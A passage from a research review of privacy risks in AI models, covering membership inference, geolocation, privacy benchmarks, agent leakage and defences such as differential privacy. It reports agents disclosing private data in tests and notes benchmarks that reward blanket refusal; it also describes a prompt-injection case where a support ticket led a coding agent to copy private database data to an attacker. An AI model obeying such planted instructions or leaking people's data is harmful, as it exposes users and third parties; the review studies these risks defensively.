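| Old Flickr photographs and new ones | 0.991 | 0.666 |
| Web pictures and DALL-E pictures | 0.874 | 0.718 |
| Two groups, both in the training data | 0.973 | 0.848 |
| Two groups, neither in the training data | 0.996 | 0.799 |
| COCO photographs, split at random | 0.490 | 0.543 |

MaxRényi-K% separated groups with the same membership status better than it separated members from non-members. This shows that the attack itself is sensitive to the kind of picture, which is stronger evidence against the original scores than the blind classifier alone. On the random split, no attack scored above 0.60 on any of four models.

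The differences between groups aren't always visible, so a person checking them by eye could easily think them well matched. In the first set, the older photographs contained more wildlife, such as giraffes, and a classifier that only counted objects reached 0.820. On the DALL-E set, counting objects was nearly useless, but a simple measure of fine texture separated the groups almost perfectly, at 0.996.

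*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a LLaVA-style model built entirely from public data. Using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of the model's three training stages, it tested ten attack variants, which had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527. The lowest score, from the projector stage, is further from 0.5 than chance would explain. At that stage, a blind classifier could still tell the groups apart slightly, with an AUC of 0.583. The paper calls practical membership inference nearly impossible, which is too broad a conclusion from one 7-billion-parameter model and attacks mostly developed for text.

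Zhu and colleagues looked for a stronger signal by training classifiers on the models' internal states. Most AUCs stayed below 0.65, and moving from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters didn't help. They then found three conditions that did, all familiar from language models:

- **Repeated fine-tuning.** After ten passes over a set of charts or scanned documents, the best AUCs were 0.609 and 0.652.
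- **The exact training caption.** With it, the best AUCs were 0.793 and 0.767 after only three passes.
- **Many pictures at once.** Averaging scores over up to 100 pictures made a weak signal much clearer.

The caption made more difference than seven extra passes of training. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage they don't have with text, because many developers replace web captions with better ones they write or generate themselves.

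### Guessing a hidden object

The attacks above need token probabilities. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that works without them. It prompts the model for several descriptions of the same picture and treats close agreement between them as a sign of membership. The attack performed near chance on Zhu and colleagues' random split.

In *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) hide part of an image and ask the model about it. If a black patch covers an object on a table, the object could be a cup, a plate or a bowl, so a model that reliably picks the right one may have memorized the picture.

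1. Software finds the main objects in the picture and covers one with a black patch.
2. Another AI model proposes plausible alternatives to the hidden object.
3. For a second type of question, the software turns the picture grey and asks for an object's original colour.
4. A reasoning model that has only a text description judges how plausible the wrong answers are. The attack drops questions that general knowledge could settle.
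5. The target model answers each remaining question four times, and its share of correct answers is the membership score.

On the old and new Flickr photographs, the average AUC over three open models was 0.572 for one picture. Pooling 10 pictures raised it to 0.695, and pooling 30 raised it to 0.823. (The paper's text gives 0.794 as the average for 10 pictures, but that is the figure for LLaVA alone.) Pooling also makes the ten-year gap between the two groups easier to detect, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the models memorized the photographs.

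Yin and colleagues also built a fairer test from DAM, a model that describes selected parts of a picture and has public training data. They drew 200 members and 200 non-members from the same collection, and the AUC was 0.584. This is about 2.9 standard errors above chance, so the signal is probably real, though very weak for a single picture. DAM also did best on regions that its developers had marked and described for training, which supports the idea that it answers the questions from memory. Min-K%, which needs token probabilities, reached 0.743 on the same pictures. That is much higher than its score on Zhu and colleagues' random split, so a blind classifier would be a useful check on this set too.

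Yin and colleagues' results for commercial models don't establish anything about membership. The AUCs were 0.566 for GPT-4o mini, 0.572 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.561 for Claude 3, with 100 pictures in each group. Each score is less than two standard errors above chance. They counted Flickr photographs uploaded before July 2024 as members, but they list training cutoffs between August 2023 and early 2024. Some of these photographs may therefore be too recent for any of the models to have trained on, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the older ones were in the training data.

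The attack is cheap. It needs about 17 queries per picture, which costs about one cent at the listed price for Claude 3.7, or $10 for 1,000 pictures. The paper incorrectly gives one cent as the cost of all 1,000.

Some newer papers report much higher scores for attacks that use only text output. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses a separate model, CLIP, to measure how well the target model's description fits the picture, and reports an AUC of 0.8211 on 300 members and 300 non-members. CLIP may match descriptions to some kinds of picture better than others, so the score can't be attributed to memorization until the attack is tested on groups of pictures with the same membership status.

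### What a supplied picture gives away

A vision-language model can reveal private information about someone using only a photograph and general knowledge, even if it never trained on that photograph. Suppose a woman posts a picture of her new bicycle outside her flat, and a stranger gives it to the model and asks where she lives. The model might read a street sign, recognize the style of the tram stop behind her, or read her name and address on a letter sticking out of her bag.

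Recognizing a person's face is a different task from inferring a location. To name someone from their face, the model must have learned that link in training or must look it up with a search tool. Location accuracy therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model could name a private person.

Vision-language models can already locate photographs accurately enough to be dangerous. *GeoShield* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs from such models, cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 located users to street level in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on privacy-sensitive photographs in which o3 was far more accurate than people without special training. Its guesses improved further when it was given clues about the context, which a stalker who knows the victim's city would already have.

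Outside tools also help models work out where a photograph was taken. *GEO-Detective* (2025) presents an agent that uses such tools in a multi-step process. It was more accurate on difficult photographs and more than halved the share of "unknown" answers. Wrong guesses can also be harmful, since they may send someone to a stranger's home.

The 60% figure applies only to o3 and one selection of photographs. A house front with a visible street offers many more clues than a sofa against a white wall, so the rate for everything people post could be much lower. Newer models may do better than o3. Test sets can mislead here, as they do in membership inference, because a system may rely on clues about who took a photograph instead of where it was taken. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that this kind of leakage changes which location systems rank highest.

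These experiments all used still images, so their rates don't transfer to video or audio. A video gives an attacker more views of a place and more frames to pool. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a fair membership test would have to assign whole clips, rather than single frames, to the member or non-member group. In audio, a voice can identify a speaker who never gives a name, and a test that compares only transcripts would miss that leak.

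## Tests of how models handle personal information in use

A model can leak personal information through how it uses its input, for example by working out from a photograph where a stranger lives. Many published "privacy scores" measure this kind of behavior: whether a model refuses an intrusive request, withholds a secret in its prompt, or can identify which disclosures are appropriate in a given setting.

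Researchers often judge disclosures by contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this view, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between AI agents, gives the example of medical data, which a patient can appropriately share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. The norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

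### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested the trustworthiness of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including how they handle privacy. In one test, the model received instructions to protect personal details, then a conversation containing some, such as a phone number, and then a user's request for them. For each of 18 types of detail, the score was the share of 100 runs in which the model gave the correct answer. With only the instructions, GPT-4 withheld every type, while GPT-3.5 revealed phone numbers and passwords. After three example exchanges in which an assistant answered such requests, both models revealed every type.

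Another test gave the model a secret, such as a person's divorce, and asked whether it could tell someone else. GPT-4 sometimes agreed when the prompt said that someone had "confidentially told" it the secret, but not when the prompt said "in confidence". When asked whether telling would be appropriate, neither model said yes in any run. The models apparently recognized the norm but did not always apply it when asked to act. Some of GPT-4's failures came from reading the question as a request to draft a message, so they may reflect the wording as much as the model's handling of privacy.

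TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, tested 16 models. Each model managed a small database of invented personal details, and a third party asked for one of those details. In one of the 280 requests, someone claiming to be from a scholarship committee asked for a person's bank account number. The score was the share of requests the model refused. GPT-4 refused 98.2%, all three Llama 2 models refused 100%, and Google's PaLM 2 refused 8.9%. When the instructions stated that privacy policy forbade disclosure, PaLM 2 also refused 100%, so its low score reflected its default behaviour more than an inability to refuse.

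TrustLLM also asked the models to rate how acceptable people would find various uses of information, such as a library using social security numbers to identify donors, and compared the ratings with those of human annotators. The correlation was 0.665 for ChatGPT but only 0.170 for Llama 2 13B and 0.101 for Llama 2 7B. Two models with perfect refusal scores were therefore poor at judging which uses people accept. The refusal test could not detect this weakness because every request in it came from an outsider, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Adding legitimate requests, such as a customer asking for her own record, would identify such a model.

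### When a correct email address is a guess

Both benchmarks also tried to recover training data, using the Enron emails. DecodingTrust used about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses. OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so the researchers assumed it included these emails, which are in the Pile, a public dataset. They gave the model a person's name and asked for that person's address, sometimes including other people's names and addresses as examples. These are GPT-4's results with one wording of the prompt.

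| Information in the prompt besides the name | Correct addresses |
|---|---|
| The email domain | 18.80% |
| One example from the same domain | 31.88% |
| Five examples from the same domain | 48.19% |
| Five examples from other domains | 0.30% |

DecodingTrust interprets the improvement as a sign that examples help the model retrieve memorized addresses. But examples from the same domain can also reveal how an organization forms its addresses. If five colleagues use an initial and a surname, anyone can guess that Maren Oduya's address begins with "moduya". DecodingTrust excluded Enron's addresses because they follow a name pattern, but other organizations have patterns too. Even with examples from other domains, GPT-4 got the part before the @ sign right 20.67% of the time, as one would expect if many people use some form of their name.

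Some personal email addresses can also be guessed from the owner's name. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying the behaviour of language models, reproduces a prompt of this type in which two of the example addresses are simply the listed name followed by "@aol.com". Another ends in four digits that look like a year, which would be much harder to guess. A fair test would also ask for addresses at the same domains that the model can't have trained on, and count only how far the model's success rate on the original addresses exceeds its rate on these.

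DecodingTrust's other version of the test gave the models up to 200 tokens of the email text preceding the address, without examples. GPT-4 got at most 3.97% of the addresses right and GPT-3.5 at most 5.23%. These lower figures are probably closer to what the models had memorized, though the text of an email can also contain clues to the address.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, still uses the Enron test. It counts refusals separately from correct addresses, which is an improvement, but its overall "leakage rate" averages the rates for the full address, the username and the domain. A model that got the domain right on 90% of prompts and never got a username right would have a leakage rate of 30% without revealing a full address.

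### Refusal without protection

A model may refuse to give a personal detail it has memorized, or it may answer with one it made up. TrustLLM's version of the Enron test includes an example of each.

| Model and prompt | Refused | Correct, all prompts | Correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, five examples | 80% | 14% | 70% |
| Koala 13B, no examples | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 2 70B refused four times out of five but usually gave the correct address when it answered. Koala 13B almost always answered but never gave a correct address. Llama would therefore do better on a test that scores only refusals, and Koala on one that penalizes only correct addresses. The table can't show which model had memorized more, because the prompts differed and Llama may have guessed some correct addresses from a name pattern.

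If a model has memorized Oduya's phone number, its refusals protect her only until someone gets around them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probability it assigns to the number or fine-tune it to stop refusing. Fine-tuning also made GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal *New York Times* employees' addresses. If a model invents a number, it hasn't leaked anything about Oduya, but the person who owns that number may get calls meant for her.

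### TrustGen

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) deliberately ignore this distinction in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*. They count only refusal as a sign that a language model understands privacy, whether the answer it would otherwise give is real or fabricated. This rule is defensible for judging conduct, since a model that gives out an invented home address would presumably give out a real one, but it does not measure leakage.

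The TrustGen benchmark generates new test questions automatically so that it doesn't go out of date. The version at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference covers 39 models. The detailed results below are from the 2025 paper, which tested models released by early 2025.

One privacy test for language models measures how often they refuse malicious questions. Software gathers privacy incidents and laws from the web, and a language model turns them into malicious questions with a cover story. In one, a thriller writer asks how a character could use technology to secretly collect students' private information. GPT-4o judges whether the tested model refused. Claude 3 Haiku refused 94.8% of the questions, GPT-4o 75.3% and Llama 3.1 70B 57.8%.

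A model could answer the thriller writer without using any facts about real people. Another sample question, from a law student who wants to get around Algeria's restrictions on selling goods that infringe intellectual property, does not involve personal information at all. The score mostly measures how readily a model refuses suspicious requests, and helping someone with a legitimate purpose does not raise it.

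**Vision-language models.** The questions are about photographs with private content, again with a cover story, and the score is again the refusal rate. Llama 3.2 11B refused 93.8% of the questions, the 90-billion-parameter version 82.9%, GPT-4o 56.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 44.5%. But the larger Llama model also often replied to TrustGen's ethics questions that it would not engage in the conversation, and its accuracy on them was 1.96%. Its privacy score may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse more than recognition of private content.

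The test for image generators asks for a picture such as a bank card with its number showing. A vision-language model then checks whether the main object is there, whether text or digits appear where they should, and whether they have a realistic format and meaning. A picture that meets all three conditions counts as a leak. On requests about individuals, HunyuanDiT scored 62.5 out of 100 and DALL-E 3 scored 72.2, where a higher score means fewer leaks.

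Under this rule, an invented card number in the right format counts as a leak. The extraction test on Stable Diffusion was stricter, requiring a generated picture to be nearly identical to a training picture. TrustGen's check for the main object prevents a generator from scoring well because it can't draw a card at all. However, a generator that draws the card with illegible digits still scores better than one that draws the digits clearly.

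The ICLR abstract of *TrustGen* lists privacy among the areas where leading models still have significant limitations. For language models, this finding is based on refusal rates, which don't show how much personal data the models have memorized. Other recent benchmarks score privacy the same way, including *FinTrust* (2025), a finance benchmark that records how often models answer privacy-related questions. *FinTrust* found that hinting at privacy in a model's instructions seemed to work better than mentioning it outright, so these scores also depend on how the tester words the instructions.

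### Personal traits from ordinary posts

Attribute inference can look like an innocent request for help reading a text. Mireshghallah and Li cite work by Staab and colleagues (2024) showing that language models can infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation that contains no direct identifiers. Before 2024, most research on this problem concerned attacks on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent text. Anyone can paste posts into a chatbot without the expertise those attacks required.

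Inference of personal traits is difficult to test fairly with posts from real accounts. The model may have trained on the same person's profile, so a correct answer could be recall instead of inference. Testers could reduce this risk by using posts written after the model's training data ended, or posts written for invented people whose traits they choose.

A model with a search tool can also collect facts that are already public but scattered. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's deep research feature finding the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pets' names are common answers to password recovery questions, so this fact can help someone take over an account. They report that gathering such details costs less than $1 per task, with an F1 score above 0.94. F1 combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of facts found, and 1 is perfect. The figure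 is a rough indication because their sources include a public code repository. People with little about them online would be harder targets.

### Hidden prompts and retrieved documents

An attacker can often get a hidden prompt by asking for it, as in the work NIST cites. Du and colleagues describe how an attacker can instead reconstruct the prompt from the model's outputs. This method doesn't require the model to repeat its instructions, so training it to refuse requests for them would not be enough.

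In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) study how much routine outputs reveal about the rest of a model's input. They treat this as a guessing game in which an attacker sees ordinary outputs and guesses whether a certain fact was in the input. The game is much like membership inference, but it concerns the model's current input instead of its training data.

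Fairoze and colleagues applied this to the memories that providers store to personalize answers, using sets of 15 facts from one user's profile. Suppose an assistant's memory records that its user is pregnant, and she asks for a dinner menu to send to friends. The menu doesn't mention the pregnancy, but it may leave out wine and raw fish more often than it otherwise would. An attacker who knows how the assistant normally answers could use that difference to infer that she is pregnant. The researchers also tested whether social security numbers could be extracted from personal assistants built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

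They argue that a memory has already leaked if it measurably shaped an unrelated output, even if nobody can read its contents. This test catches effects that a search for repeated text would miss, but it seems too broad as a definition of harm. A slight statistical change that only a tester with many samples could detect does less damage than an assistant disclosing a pregnancy.

Many applications also use retrieval, in which software searches a private collection and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. A membership test on such a system asks whether a document is in that collection. Du and colleagues list several methods:

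- Planting instructions that make the model disclose its input.
- Checking how closely an answer resembles the document.
- Measuring how much the document influences the answer.

They consider these attacks highly effective. A successful attack on a clinic's assistant that searches patient notes could reveal that someone is a patient there.

The usual cautions about membership tests still apply, because the model may know the fact from training or the collection may hold another document with the same content. An operator can check for these cases in minutes by running the system with and without the document, since this requires no retraining. The operator can also delete the document so that the system can no longer retrieve it.

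### Agents and memory

An agent is a model that can act through software, for example by reading a mailbox and sending replies. It can leak information even when nobody attacks it. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gives an example in which someone in human resources asks GPT-6 Astra to send an update on a job candidate using material from Gmail and Google Docs, and the model discloses sensitive information that the update didn't need. Agents were much better at withholding identifiers, such as a credit card number, than contextual details, such as what a person likes. A test that looks only for identifiers would therefore miss the contextual details that agents protect less well.

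Attackers can also plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Mireshghallah and Li describe an incident involving the database service Supabase. A malicious user hid instructions in a support ticket, and a coding agent with full access to the database followed them, copying private data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. The attack works only if the agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would block it, but many useful agents need all three.

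Memory can also expose personal information, because a fact a user mentions in one conversation can turn up in another. *PiSAs* (2026) measured this in systems where agents serve several users. The table compares agents without memory to agents with both private and shared memory.

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate disclosures in messages between agents, under the "High" privacy prompt | 9.9% | 6.4% |
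| Violations of the limits on who may see information, across privacy prompts | 14.9–28.0% | 35.6–50.0% |

The agents sent fewer messages because they could look things up in memory, and the privacy violations moved from the messages to memory. Checking only the messages would therefore make it look as if memory had improved privacy. Memory also made the agents' work more complete, by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, so developers have a strong reason to keep it.

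Many benchmarks can't detect leaks between conversations because, as *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out, they clear the agent's memory after each task. If an agent receives a password to repair a database and later uses it in an unrelated task, a benchmark with separate tasks can't record the violation. A valid test has to follow information across a series of tasks and users. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) proposes a benchmark of privacy risks across sessions.

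### The dispute over memorization research

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers spend too much effort on memorization and too little on the most pressing harms. In their view, verbatim reproduction of pre-training data poses no significant risk for text that appears fewer than four times, and known attacks on pre-training data work poorly. Meanwhile, people tell chatbots about their health and finances, and agents gain access to private accounts. Of the 1,322 papers they sorted, 5.8% dealt with inferring traits, 2.0% with leakage through prompts, retrieval and agents, and 0.2% with gathering scattered facts.

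The smallest shares are uncertain. GPT-4.1 classified the papers, and a human check of 50 found that it classified 96% correctly. A sample that size would contain about one paper on leakage through agents and context, and probably none on gathering facts, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy in those categories. The count also starts in 2016, well before chatbots and agents were widely used. Several of the agent studies described above came out in the second half of 2026, so the gap may be closing.

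Their evidence of harm is also uneven. The largest incidents they describe include a breach at OmniGPT that exposed more than 34 million user messages, and over 370,000 Grok conversations that became publicly searchable after users pressed a share button. Both leaks were serious, but the models played no part in them. These incidents support spending more on ordinary security and clearer interfaces, but they don't show how often inference or careless agents harm people.

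*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) found that people anticipate harm from the use of their personal data even when the data isn't private, nobody leaks it and there is no malicious adversary. This supports the broader view of privacy, though the study measured expected harm rather than harm people had experienced.

Training-data leakage is easier to measure than leakage in use, as defenders of memorization research can point out, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. For *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, researchers inserted biographies and chats into the training data, so they know exactly which facts a model could have memorized. Tests of conduct also require a judgement about which disclosures are appropriate, and people disagree about that. But a tester can plant secrets in an agent's mailbox as easily as in a training set, and people will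 rarely disagree about whether an agent has sent a bank account number to a stranger.

A stronger reply is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A company can correct an agent's instructions, clear its memory or remove a document from a search collection, but it can't remove a phone number from copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Those copies also remain open to attacks that researchers haven't invented yet. Llama 1 was already public when probabilistic tests found memorized passages that the standard 50-token test had missed. Du and colleagues describe attacks on pre-training data as a growing threat for this reason, and they also want more research on leaks in use.

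A model that has memorized personal records exposes everyone in those records to anyone who has a copy of the model. Information that an agent sends to the wrong person is just as hard to take back, but each mistake usually exposes only one person or a few, and the developer can prevent the next one. The case for testing memorization first is strongest for open-weight models and models fine-tuned on sensitive data, and Mireshghallah and Li themselves accept that memorization during fine-tuning is a real risk. The case is weaker for a hosted assistant that reads its users' email, where it is probably more urgent to test how the assistant handles the information it reads.

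The two problems also overlap, because providers train models on many users' conversations. Mireshghallah and Li note that xAI, which makes Grok, can't remove data from a model that has already trained on it. A secret that someone tells a chatbot today may therefore end up in the weights of a later model, and deleting the conversation would not remove it from them.

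## Trials of protections against leakage

A secret that never enters the training data can't end up in the model's weights, but developers can't read trillions of tokens to find every secret before training. Instead, they use software to remove repeated text and personal details from the data, add noise during training, or try to make a trained model forget specific data. A good trial runs the same attack on models with and without the protection, and reports the protection's drawbacks.

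### Removing duplicates

Language models reproduce repeated text far more often than its share of the data would suggest. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. This is only a correlation, and frequently copied text may be easier to memorize for other reasons. A comparison of two 1.5-billion-parameter models is better evidence. One was trained on the web collection C4 and the other on a version of C4 without repeated runs of 50 or more tokens. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each model and counted the distinct 400-character strings that matched the training data.

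| | Ordinary C4 | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Training strings generated | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| AUC of the zlib score | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AUC of a comparison with GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Removing duplicates from the training data cut the amount of text the model copied from it by a factor of 21, with little or no loss of performance. Two AUC scores measure how well an attacker can distinguish the copied strings from the model's other output. The higher score barely fell, so an attacker gets much less training text but can still recognize it.

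Removing duplicates by exact matching misses near-copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted ten copies each of 100-token passages in books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. A membership test had an AUC of 0.90 when the copies were identical and 0.87 when each had four tokens changed, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Spacing the four changes evenly was enough to evade software that looks for 50 matching tokens in a row. In the Pile, almost 30% of the duplicated passages also had a near-copy this close. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that more capable models respond to reworded duplicates much as they do to exact ones. That paper studies wasted training rather than leakage, but its finding suggests that exact matching will protect larger models less well.

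Duplicate removal does little to protect a phone number. A number in the footer of a hundred pages is much shorter than the 50-token minimum for a match, so it stays in the training data if the text around it varies. Maren Oduya's number appears on only one page, so there is no duplicate to remove. An early paper on the technique, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), warned that duplicate removal was not sufficient to protect bank passwords or medical records.

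### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing, as *LLM-PBE* (2024) describes it, uses one program to tag names, addresses and similar items, and another to delete them or replace them with a label such as "[NAME]" or a random alternative. With labels, Oduya's line would become "[NAME], [PHONE]". If the tagger doesn't recognize "Oduya" as a name, the name stays in the data.

*PII-Scope* (2024) attacked two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, one fine-tuned on the Enron emails and one on a scrubbed copy. Scrubbing lowered the extraction rate but didn't bring it to zero. Testing with one query per person badly understated the remaining leakage, and further queries raised the rate proportionally more for the scrubbed model. As in the other Enron tests, some of the successful extractions from the scrubbed model may be guesses.

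How much scrubbing harms a model's performance depends on the task. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that scrubbing medical and legal data before fine-tuning reduced general quality only modestly. But the models did much worse on tasks that legitimately require personal details, such as editing a letter that the user supplies. They often wrote a placeholder where the name or date should have been.

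Removing one person's details from the training data can expose another person's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that models retrained without some personal details memorized others that the earlier models had not. Adding personal details increased memorization of other people's details by up to about 7.5 times. A developer who honours a removal request and retrains therefore has to test whether the new model leaks other people's details too.

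Tests of scrubbed text can also give misleading results. If a model identifies the person in an anonymized document, the scrubbing may have failed, or the original may have been in the model's training data. The computer scientist Ivan Habernal raised this problem in a talk described in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*.

### How DP-SGD works

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a model, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as personal. The usual way to achieve it is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. For each training example, the gradient lists how the loss would change with each weight. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD works as follows:

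1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every entry, with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. Add the step to a running account of the privacy spent.

Take a model with two weights, a batch of three examples, C = 1 and σ = 0.6.

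| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Weather report | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Oduya's line | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 2.0). If the noise is (0.5, −0.7), the total becomes (0.8, 1.3), and dividing by three gives (0.27, 0.43). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by −0.027 and −0.043. Oduya's line moved the total by a distance of 1, which is hard to detect under noise of about 0.6 per weight. In ordinary training, it would have moved the total by 10.

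A single training step reveals little, but the privacy loss accumulates over thousands of steps. Accounting software calculates the total epsilon, for a chosen delta, from the noise level, the number of steps and the probability that a given record is in a batch. A lower probability means less privacy loss.

The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so developers can make it smaller relative to the gradients by using very large batches. Google's VaultGemma, which has about a billion weights, used σ = 0.61 and about 518,000 sequences per step. Across a billion weights, that noise has a total length of about 19,000 × C. The summed gradients could reach at most 518,000 × C, if they all pointed the same way. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the largest possible sum, and the model would learn almost nothing from a step.

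### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open-weight model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start, at an epsilon of 2.0 and a delta of about one in nine billion. At its release it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way. It was still the only privately pre-trained model tested in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026).

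The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. The software packed short documents together, split long ones, and could include the same document up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate record, so for a document included seven times the guarantee weakens to an epsilon of 14, which ensures almost no protection.

The developers tested for memorization by running the standard 50-token test on about a million training passages. They found no exact matches and none within a 10% edit distance, while every earlier Gemma model and Gemma 3 had a detectable rate. Given zero matches, the true rate for passages sampled this way is probably below three in a million. The model could still have memorized a few heavily repeated passages, which a random sample could easily miss.

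The loss of capability was large. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers rated it as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%, and GPT-2 scored 39.1% even though it was older than the articles. The noise added to protect privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training data, scored 50.3% but is twice the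 size.

### Private fine-tuning

Starting from an ordinary model and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning takes less computation. Researchers commonly state that this badly degrades performance. Dong (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, refers to "substantial utility degradation", and Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, say that developers must often accept mediocre models. Both sets of researchers propose a remedy, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Khadangi and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts the clipping and noise during training, improved performance on downstream tasks by an average of 5.6%, so some of the usual loss comes from poor settings.

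Ramesh and colleagues measured the loss for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 355 articles on AI and science that they chose because GPT-J's pre-training data did not contain them. The table gives the percentages of claims that were supported in the articles the model then wrote on those 355 topics.

| Version of GPT-J | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
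|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Making fine-tuning private lowered scores by 2.5 to 6.1 points, while ordinary fine-tuning had raised them by only 4.8 points on the AI articles and 4.0 on the science articles. At epsilon 8, the private model lost the whole gain on AI and about two thirds of the gain on science. It retained GPT-J's existing knowledge, with no significant difference on articles from the pre-training data. Private fine-tuning therefore seems suitable for tasks that draw on existing knowledge, but poorly suited to teaching a model new facts.

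This follows from the method's purpose, because DP-SGD treats a rare fact about malaria the same way as a rare fact about Oduya. In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At an epsilon of 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even those it processed 60 times in each of 15 passes. The dataset had only 580 statements per pass, so the noise was unusually strong relative to the gradients, and the model would probably do better with a larger dataset.

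Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested how well differential privacy protects fine-tuning data against membership inference. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on two datasets unlike its pre-training data and attacked it using a reference model fine-tuned in the same way. The attack's average AUC was 0.98 without differential privacy, 0.73 at epsilon 8 and 0.61 at epsilon 0.1. The AUC of an attack that used only the public base model for comparison fell from 0.88 without differential privacy to 0.51 at epsilon 8. They found no noticeable loss of performance on other kinds of text.

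The result at epsilon 0.1 can't be right as it stands. When delta is negligible, differential privacy limits the AUC to

AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 0.525 at epsilon 0.1. Marek and colleagues reported the best AUC from a search over attack settings, which inflates scores, and there may also be a fault in the test sets or the privacy accounting. An error of this size wouldn't cancel the fall from 0.98 to 0.73, but it undermines their advice to keep epsilon below 0.1.

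Private fine-tuning does not protect data the model has already memorized during pre-training. With most of the methods that Marek and colleagues tried, the model often still reproduced more than 460 passages from its pre-training data. Some personal details in the fine-tuning data can also leak. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) found that differential privacy greatly reduced such leaks but did not eliminate them, and recommends scrubbing the data as well.

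### Unlearning and its tests

Unlearning is used when a model has already been trained on data that should be removed, for instance when somebody asks a company to erase their records. It aims to produce a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without those records. Retraining costs too much, so unlearning methods make small changes to the trained model instead. Some raise the loss on the unwanted text or penalize the unwanted answers, and others disturb the model's internal representation of the topic.

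Many tests use TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, use unlearning to try to remove a few, and compare the result with a model that never trained on the removed authors. Forget quality measures how similar the two models are on questions about those authors, and the best score is 1.

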